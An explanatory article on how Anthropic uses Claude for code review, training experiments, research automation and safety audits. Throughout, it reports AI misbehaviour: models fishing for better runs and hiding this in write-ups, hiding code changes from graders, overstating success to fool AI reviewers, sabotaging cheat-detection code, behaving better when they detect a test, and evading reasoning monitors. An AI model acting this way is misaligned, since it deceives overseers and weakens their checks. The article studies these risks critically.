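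CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 AI-assisted open-source pull requests with 150 that people wrote without AI. The AI-assisted group had about 1.7 times as many issues and 1.5 to 2 times as many security problems. CodeRabbit and Faros both benefit when companies worry about AI-written code. The CodeRabbit study also dates from December 2025, so it covers models much weaker than those Anthropic used in September 2026.

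Academic findings are more mixed. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort*, from January 2026, examined 33,707 pull requests written by agents. About 28% merged almost instantly, mostly small and well-defined changes, but agents often abandoned their work when reviewers gave subjective feedback. The study did not measure how many bugs remained after review. In *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, which analysed 1,154 online posts, one developer complained of being "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

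This is all consistent with Anthropic's employment study, which found similar reversal rates for agent-written and hand-written code. Anthropic had a head start with agents, and it has a review system that most companies could not afford to run on every change. The outside figures are better evidence of what can happen when a company starts producing much more code without improving its checks.

### Claude Ship

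On 23 November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Ship, which offers customers more of this process. It combines Code Review with two agents that are still in beta. PR Steward repairs failed checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to review comments. Claude Approvals can approve a change if the customer's policy allows it. GitHub had let its Copilot assistant approve pull requests since September, according to *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026). The headline *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that Claude can now correct a change as well as judge it.

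The policy is a file in the customer's repository. It might let Claude approve changes to documentation but require approval from one person for ordinary code and two for payment code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the strictest rule applies, so a pull request that touches all three needs approval from two people. Claude reads the policy from the main version of the codebase, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval.

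*Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that Claude Ship may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Most AI products carry a similar disclaimer, but it matters more for a tool that approves code, because a change may be merged without anyone else looking at it.

Anthropic's product page *Claude Ship* advises customers to start in observe mode, in which Claude posts its decision but approves nothing. Customers can start enforcing the policy once Claude's decisions match their reviewers'. Agreement is a weak test if the reviewers only skim, because Claude would match them by approving almost everything. Anthropic gave this kind of skimming as its reason for building Code Review.

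Even in observe mode, adding a policy normally stops automatic Code Review for pull requests whose files the policy covers completely, according to *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (ryanvale, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese programming forum. To keep those reviews, the team has to request Code Review in the relevant rule. The policy's conditions also can't use test results, so the team must separately set GitHub to block changes that fail their tests.

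GitHub can also count a bot's approval towards the number of approvals a repository requires. A training course from Anthropic therefore recommends requiring approval from code owners, making sure all the owners are people, and keeping their login details away from agents. It also recommends cancelling earlier approvals after each new commit, because an agent could otherwise change the code after a person had approved it.

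*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command called /ship that lets developers try much of this on their own. It opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the problems it classifies as real, and keeps working on new comments and failed checks for up to seven days. It doesn't commit pending changes to files that appear to contain passwords or that set the rules for agents and automated checks, so a developer has to commit those by hand.

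## Claude's part in experiments and training data

Code review can show that a training program works, but not that the experiment was worth running. According to 金融界's report on the amended filing, Claude takes part in experiments and in processing training data, as well as coding. The report doesn't give Claude's share of either activity, and "takes part" could cover anything from drawing a graph to choosing the research question. The closest figure is from a measurement Anthropic published in September 2026, in which Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work.

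### Running a training experiment

A training experiment changes one part of the process that sets a model's numbers to see whether the model improves. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a small model learns arithmetic better if the easy problems come first. The researcher or Claude turns this into a prediction about the score on a fixed test. Claude then writes a version of the training program that sorts the problems by difficulty and changes nothing else.

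Two runs of the same program can give different scores, because training starts from random numbers. Claude therefore trains perhaps five models with each ordering and watches for crashes while they run. It then checks whether the scores differ more between the two groups than within them. If they do, somebody has to decide whether the idea is worth testing on a large model, which costs far more.

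In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents did almost all of the research themselves. The agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Nine agents worked in parallel and shared findings in a common forum, according to The Next Web. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and used the results to choose the next ones.

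The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor was the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling was the strong model's score when it trained on correct answers. With a floor of 60 points and a ceiling of 80, for example, recovering 23% of the gap would mean scoring 64.6, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing power.

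Anthropic acknowledged that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. That was a large contribution, because a numerical score lets agents compare many ideas without asking a person which is best, and few research questions have such a score.

### Inventing a training method without help

A test by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, had a much less impressive result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and no internet access. The models had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one for post-training, the stage that improves a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization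 (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it slowed training. When the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that fell outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods.

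Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning versions of the model saved partway through training. If random variation typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

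The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on part of SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several failed experiments. So part of the difficulty was implementing a known idea, as well as finding a new one.

The test was hard because researchers tend to publish the methods that work, so the models had to match one human success chosen from an unknown number of attempts. It also covered only one invention. Still, it is better evidence than the supervision project on whether Claude can do research unaided, because outsiders designed it and checked the results by hand. The misleading write-ups are a problem even when a person directs the work, because that person has to find out which of Claude's results are real.

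METR (2026) saw a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

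The September system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a newer assessment by METR (2026), but much of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

### Producing, filtering and grading training data

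To make its next model better at fixing bugs, a company can have Claude insert bugs into working programs and describe the symptoms as a user would. Claude can make thousands of these exercises overnight. Claude or an ordinary program then removes duplicates, exercises whose tests pass with the bug still in place, and exercises that no model can solve. During training, the new model attempts each exercise, and tests check its repair. Tests can't check whether an explanation is clear, so Claude may grade that against written criteria. Training then makes the new model more likely to do whatever earned high grades.

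Anthropic documented a version of this process in its 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*, before it had released Claude. Bai and colleagues used about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People wrote about 42,000 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. A model answered each prompt, criticised its own answer using a written principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model read pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better followed a principle. The researchers used those choices to train another model, which graded answers in the next stage of training. People wrote the principles and still judged which answers were most helpful.

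Owen and Bye list creating datasets among the things AI can already do, and cite a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its R1 model. DeepSeek's researchers had an intermediate version of the model write several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. They also removed answers that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 worked examples, which they used to train the final version. The researchers chose the problems and the filtering rules.

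A filter has to be very accurate if most of the candidates are bad. Suppose a model writes a million answers, of which 100,000 are correct, and Claude accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Claude then accepts 45,000 wrong answers, so 31% of the resulting training data is wrong. The 5% error rate alone would not reveal this problem, but a person who checked a few hundred accepted answers would notice it.

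Neither example shows how much of this work Claude does at Anthropic today. Claude's share of the coding doesn't show it either, because a 100-line script can produce a million training examples.

### A 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic's June paper includes three tests of narrower research skills. In the first, which the company repeats for every model it releases, Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude changes the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

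Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The same researcher might get much further in a week.

The size of the speed-up depends on how wasteful the original program was. If a program spends 98% of its time on something unnecessary, removing it makes the program 50 times as fast. Engineers would have found waste on that scale long ago in the programs that train Claude. Anthropic therefore warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparison between models more informative. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 included a harder starting point, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Contestants build on one another's records, so they have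 already removed most of the obvious waste.

Anthropic's test also leaves out everything before and after the optimising. Before the test starts, someone has chosen speed as the goal and decided how to measure it and which shortcuts to forbid.

### 76% success on open-ended tasks

The second measure comes from real Claude Code sessions at Anthropic. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate success rates from Anthropic's chart for four levels of difficulty.

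| Type of task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% |

Open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer will look like. One example was the two-hour search for the debugging flag that crashed training jobs.

Staff choose which tasks to give Claude, so the mix changes over time. If engineers learned which problems Claude handles badly and kept those for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. If they trusted newer models with harder problems, the success rate would understate the improvement. The rise of more than 50 percentage points in eight months is probably too large to be mainly due to the mix of tasks, but the exact success rate is less certain. A session can also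 count as a success when the engineer accepts a wrong answer and discovers the mistake later.

If Claude succeeds at single tasks 76% of the time, it would complete a project that needs five such tasks in a row only about 25% of the time, assuming the tasks succeed independently. A researcher who notices a failure can have Claude try again, which is one reason supervised work goes much better than unsupervised work.

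### Choosing the next step in 64% of cases

For the third test, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open question with Claude, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments just before the researcher took a detour that set the investigation back. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

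Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. With only 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when the person was about to go wrong, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that Claude generally has better research judgment than the researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held everywhere, people would have to be about to go wrong at more than two-thirds of all decisions for Claude's suggestion to be better at least half the time. That seems very unlikely for experienced researchers.

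The judge also knew what had happened after the researcher's choice but had to guess what would have happened after Claude's. This probably hurt the researchers in the first set, where the judge could see their choices fail, and helped them in the second. Running both suggestions to the end would be fairer but much more expensive.

The test doesn't cover choosing what to investigate. Anthropic said large gaps remained between Claude and people in choosing goals. One employee described the division of labour as "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them".

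### The research automation index

Anthropic's September measurements are meant to cover all of its AI R&D rather than selected skills. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 entries, of which 378 are the narrowest categories of task. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model then assigned a level of automation.

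The levels run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, which appears to be what Anthropic means by "lead", Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and no work reached AL5. More than 90% of the work was collaboration or above.

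IT之家 credits the scale to Epoch AI, which has proposed a detailed list of AI research tasks modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Epoch AI cautioned that even a perfect list would only be a start, because someone would still have to measure how AI performs on each task.

The meaning of the 26% figure depends on how the categories are weighted. If every narrow category counts equally, Claude led about 98 of the 378. Those 98 could take up much more or much less than 26% of researchers' time, because formatting results and choosing the design of the next model could each be one category.

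The share of work Claude leads can also jump when Claude improves only slightly. In August, at least 64% of the work was at the collaboration level, just below leading. If Claude needs a little less help with many of those tasks, the share it leads could double without any change in what it can do alone. The rise since February may partly reflect the same effect.

Sampling from written records probably overstates Claude's part. Agents leave a record of nearly everything they do, while a researcher may reject an idea on a walk or settle a question in an unrecorded conversation. Anthropic drew up its list of tasks from July's records. If it used the same list for February, it left out tasks that staff had stopped doing by July and included some that may hardly have existed in February, such as supervising large groups of agents.

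### Claude as the judge of Claude

Anthropic used a separate Claude model to assign the levels, so the model that researched a task did not grade its own findings. That can catch careless mistakes, but two Claude models may both tend to give AI too much credit, just as Claude's code reviewers may miss the same kinds of problems.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, suggests how large such an error could be. It compared human ratings of AI-completed freelance projects with those of an automated judge. The two matched closely on earlier models, which had success rates of about 3%. On newer models, the judge greatly overstated success, giving GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% compared with 6.25% from people, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8% compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

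Judging a finished freelance project differs from reading records to see who did the work, so Anthropic's judge may not make the same error. But even if it exaggerated Claude's share by a factor of three, Claude would have led nearly 9% of the work in August, far more than in February. The evidence that Claude's share rose is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how large it is. Anthropic could check the size by having researchers rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

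The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could make the same check. METR has already had unusual access. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, and attributed much of a recent speed-up in development to AI. This finding supports the general picture but doesn't verify the 26%. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't use it to check the index.

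In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

### Why 90% of coding and 26% of research can both be true

The coding figure measures the share of code that Claude writes, while the research figure measures the share of kinds of work that Claude carries out with people only supervising. Suppose a researcher chooses a question, works out an experiment with Claude, has Claude write and run the program, and interprets the results with Claude. Claude wrote 100% of the code but led only one of the four tasks, or 25%.

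Much research also produces no code. Deciding to abandon an approach, for example, may save a month of work without changing a line. Claude can also write every line of a program without leading the task. In the Claude Code study, people still made most of the planning decisions.

Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, so the 26% doesn't mean that people did the other 74% without it. That broader measure is closer to what many readers would take "AI does 90%" to mean. The 26% also doesn't mean that research needed 26% fewer people, because somebody still has to supervise the tasks that Claude leads.

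### Agents, oversight and computing power

The September measurements also covered how Anthropic supervised the roughly 30,000 agents inside the company. One monitoring system checks actions before agents carry them out and can block them. In August, it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. The low rate could mean that agents rarely attempt dangerous actions or that the monitor misses many of them. To find out which, Anthropic would need to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor blocks.

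A second system reviews what agents have already done. Most of this checking is automatic, as it is for Claude's code. Each week the system marks about 100,000 transcripts for further checks, and about 50 with the highest priority, or one in 2,000, go to human reviewers.

Third, Anthropic measured how it divides its computing power. From 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D went to safety research. When it counted only R&D carried out by AI, the share was about 12%. That week may not be typical, since a large training run could use most of the company's computers and lower the safety share.

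Anthropic called the 6% conservative. It excluded work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the computing power for classifiers, the programs that screen Claude's use for danger. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, so its share of staff could be much higher than 6%. The project on weak supervisors used only about $18,000 of computing power, a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run would cost.

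## Claude's part in evaluations and safety audits

Anthropic also uses Claude to test new models before releasing them. 金融界's report on the amended filing says Claude takes part in model evaluations and safety audits, but gives no figure for either. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as 500 requests with a rule for marking the answers. A safety audit is a more open-ended search for harmful or deceptive behaviour, in which the tester can follow up anything suspicious. Much of the public evidence on Claude's role comes from system cards, the technical reports that Anthropic publishes with new models.

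### How one model tests another

Suppose Anthropic wants to know whether a new model claims to have finished work it hasn't done. A researcher describes the behaviour to an older Claude model, which writes a few hundred situations that might prompt that behaviour, such as a request to fix a program that can't be fixed. The older model then plays the user in each situation and makes up the results of any commands the new model tries to run. A judge, often another Claude model, reads each conversation and scores it against written criteria. Claude can also group and summarise the worst cases, so the researcher may read twenty conversations instead of thousands.

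On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of this kind for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was released in September. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattery and false claims of finished work. At one minute per behaviour per session, a person would need almost 550 hours to do the same checks. The checking model scores every behaviour even in sessions where it is unlikely to come up, so Anthropic considers the scores most useful for comparing models.

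People still decide much of what the tests look for. In one test on elections, an AI follows instructions from Anthropic's policy experts to play a user who tries over several messages to get Claude to break the company's rules. When tested through developers' access, Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's newest small model, responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations, compared with 93% for its predecessor.

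The simulated conversations are one part of what Anthropic calls an alignment assessment, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. According to the contents list of one system card, Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company, reviewed its training data and collected reports from staff who tried it.

### Finding problems that researchers planted

An audit of a new model can't show how many problems it missed, because nobody has a full list. Researchers can instead plant a problem and see whether the auditors find it. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it had trained a model to do whatever the model believed would earn high grades in training, and to hide this aim. Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal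 workings and training data. An open copy of the experiment that anyone can use has since been announced on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an agent built on Claude. A single investigation found the hidden aim about 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. If ten independent attempts each had a 13% chance, at least one would be right about 75% of the time. So part of the difficulty is recognising the right explanation among several wrong ones. Newer models would probably do much better.

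Anthropic's published tools for this work include Petri and Bloom, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an agent explores it in conversations with the model under test. Bloom starts from one behaviour and writes a set of tests for it. When Anthropic released the tool in December 2025, it reported testing Bloom on ten models it had deliberately given odd habits. Bloom's scores separated nine of them from an ordinary Claude model. For the tenth, a manual check showed that the ordinary model had the same habit about as often.

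These results are encouraging for problems that researchers can describe in advance. They are weaker evidence about problems nobody has thought of, because Bloom can only write a test for behaviour that someone has described. The auditors in the hidden-aim experiment also knew there was something to find, whereas someone auditing an ordinary new model doesn't know whether there is.

Anthropic also tests models on misbehaviour it has already seen. During some training exercises, Claude hid changes to code from the automated system that graded its work. Anthropic later gave Sonnet 5.5 records of these sessions and asked it to summarise the work, without asking about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes in 96.2% of its summaries.

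### What people and outside testers found

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk, the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The reason was incidents during cybersecurity tests, not audit scores. A month earlier, Anthropic had called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. It judged Claude's actions in the incidents misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and never hid what they had done. It published a transcript for others to analyse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the estimate because it had become less certain.

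Anthropic still uses people in its highest-stakes evaluations. It tested Haiku 5.5's knowledge of biological weapons with automated tests alone because the model is not at the frontier, but tests of its strongest models also involve human experts and participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the result of one such exercise from November's system card. Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as relying on papers with little relevance and overrating the novelty of small changes. A judge model with the same weakness might have accepted that work.

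Some outside tests are automated too. The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies to measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded at least once 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Because Anthropic did not write the test, an improvement that large is good evidence that the models became harder to trick.

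*The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, describes what Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic, found when he used Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often made their work look more successful than it was, and this fooled AI reviewers. The models admitted the failures at once when Greenblatt asked directly. He wrote that they "frequently seem pretty misaligned", much more so than the system cards had suggested. His tasks were harder and more unusual than typical ones, which probably made such failures more common, but Anthropic's own research involves many similar tasks.

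### The circularity objection

If Claude writes the code, writes the tests and grades the results, the same weakness can affect all three. Suppose Claude tends to assume that a program worked if it reports no errors. It may write a training program that fails without an error message, write a test that checks only for error messages, and then pass the result. This can happen without bad intentions. The same objection applies to Claude's code reviews and its ratings of research automation.

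The objection is more serious if a model has a hidden aim. To pass that aim on to its successor, the model could write weaker tests or grade leniently, and the people reading its summaries might not notice. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed altered results of AI safety research among the possible harms, though it did not believe the model had dangerous aims of this sort.

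There is experimental evidence that a model can behave this way. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat in training tried, in 12% of cases, to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. The researchers had set out to produce a model that cheats, so the 12% is not an estimate for the models Anthropic sells. Anthropic's case studies also describe models that altered records, mislabelled a transcript or tried to protect another model.

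A milder worry is that Claude scores Claude's work too generously. Anthropic tests this by telling a judge model that Claude wrote a transcript and checking whether the score goes up. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the effect was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. It was larger for the older, smaller Haiku 4.5.

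That is a small bias, and Anthropic's audits don't always favour the newest model. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had slightly regressed on overall misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. But the label test measures only whether a judge favours work because it is identified as Claude's. A judge can also favour Claude's work because it applies similar standards for a good answer, and removing the label would not correct that bias.

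### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge can grade only what the model does during the test. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic looks for this awareness in the reasoning a model writes out and in the numbers it computes internally. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested or graded and did not always mention it.

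The figure has since risen. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results for four models from the November system card.

| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

For these figures, an AI investigator examined each transcript with tools for reading the tested model's internal state, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the tested model had treated the situation as a test and this had affected something it did. The measure of test awareness thus also depends on an AI grader. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

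The larger that effect is, the more an audit understates misbehaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the sessions it thinks are tests and in 6% of the rest. If it thinks 43% of an audit's sessions are tests, the audit will report misbehaviour in about 4.3% of them. In ordinary use, where it suspects a test much less often, the rate would be close to 6%.

Anthropic had measured something similar in an earlier model, Opus 4.6, by suppressing its internal signals of test awareness and repeating the audits. Anthropic reported modest increases in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Other results changed little. That was reassuring about Opus 4.6, but Mythos 5.2 is much newer and recognises tests more often than its recent predecessors.

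An outside experiment suggests that the effect has grown. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a programming exercise that tempts models to cheat. When the researcher added a line saying that the exercise belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

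peralice called the work very tentative. The comparison covers one exercise, and the added line may have worked partly as an instruction, since a model could infer from it that shortcuts were unwelcome. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the line, so the newer model seems to have improved as well as become more sensitive to tests. Still, anyone who used the version with the extra line would have reported about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

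### Checks on the graders

Anthropic used to have a variant of its previous best model, with fewer safeguards, run the audits and judge them, so that no model graded itself. For Mythos Preview, it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another part of the online summary. Score trends were consistent whichever model ran and judged the audits, and Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. This is good evidence against one model protecting its own scores, but weaker evidence about weaknesses that Claude models share. A judge from another company would be a better check for those.

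People can also grade a sample of the transcripts. When Anthropic released Bloom, it compared the judges' scores with people's. The best judge, Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. Sampling works well for common mistakes but badly for rare ones. If a judge overlooked a serious lie in 10 of 4,100 sessions, a person who read 200 of them at random would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the lies.

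A person can also wrongly doubt a correct AI grader. While testing Fable 5.2, peralice skimmed some attempts that an automated grader had marked as cheating, and the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed faulty. Closer reading showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. So spot checks need time and expertise, which Anthropic's engineers are already short of.

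Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, depend less on how the model chooses to behave. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic used one such method, which turns internal numbers into readable text, to audit Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before their release. Similar analyses in the June system card indicated that when Mythos 5 took destructive actions to complete a task, it was aware that they broke the rules. From the transcript alone, those actions might have looked like an honest mistake. These methods are still imperfect, and a model often interprets their results too, as in the measurement of test awareness.

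A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence, though only while monitors can see it. Anthropic tested whether its models could complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without an automated monitor catching them. Haiku 5.5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When the monitor couldn't, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49%.

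Outside evaluators answer the objection most directly because they can choose their own tests and graders. METR and the UK AI Security Institute both contributed tests to the system card for Mythos 5.2. Others can only review the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was but did not test the models.

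The audits are only part of Anthropic's safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking that a serious hidden problem is very unlikely. These are the alignment assessment, the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and the way it trained the models in question. The report argues separately that monitoring would probably limit the damage. Relying on more than the audits makes the case less circular, although Claude also helped to test the earlier models. The report lists undetected test awareness among its limitations.

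Anthropic made a similar argument in April, that its assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview if the model had been consistently pursuing a hidden aim. Redwood Research questioned this argument but did not consider current assessments critical, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If Redwood is right, Anthropic's rating of "low" could be correct even if its audits are much weaker than it believes, though that would stop being true as models became more capable.

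Anthropic also had Claude review the August report. The Next Web reported that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the codebase. A reviewer that can search them in a few hours may catch claims that the company's records contradict, and few outsiders have comparable access. But Mythos 5 was one of the main models whose risks the report assessed, so its approval can't resolve the objection.

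### The S-1's risk factors

Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work". It adds that such behaviour could introduce weaknesses into the training of future models (passage quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting past some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

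Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warns that because its models now contribute to its research, AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". The company doesn't give a probability for this or name a test result that would show it had happened.

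Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing. In his view, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, tries to sound like a normal company, and understates how much it would sacrifice for safety.

The wording supports part of this criticism. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns of existential risks, particularly if people misuse advanced AI or if it is "allowed to operate" with little supervision. The phrase doesn't identify who would allow it to do so. Anthropic's own agents already work with considerable autonomy. Anthropic also writes in the filing that advanced AI "could" pose such risks, which is true whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%,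 according to Nolan.

A risk-factor section is a poor guide to how likely a company thinks each risk is, because it exists to list what could hurt the investment, and lawyers write it with later lawsuits in mind. The filing's passages on safety research and on measuring alignment are also more specific than Mowshowitz's summary suggests. Two weeks after criticising the filing, he tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was low.

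## Coding interviews and junior hiring at Anthropic

If Claude writes over 90% of the code, Anthropic has less reason to test how well job applicants write code. Felix Rieseberg, who has led engineering on Claude.ai and the Claude Code desktop app, stopped giving applicants coding tests in October 2026. In his 27 October blog post *Hunger beats tenure*, Rieseberg (2026) called the coding interview dead, "at least for my team at Anthropic".

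### How one team's decision became company policy

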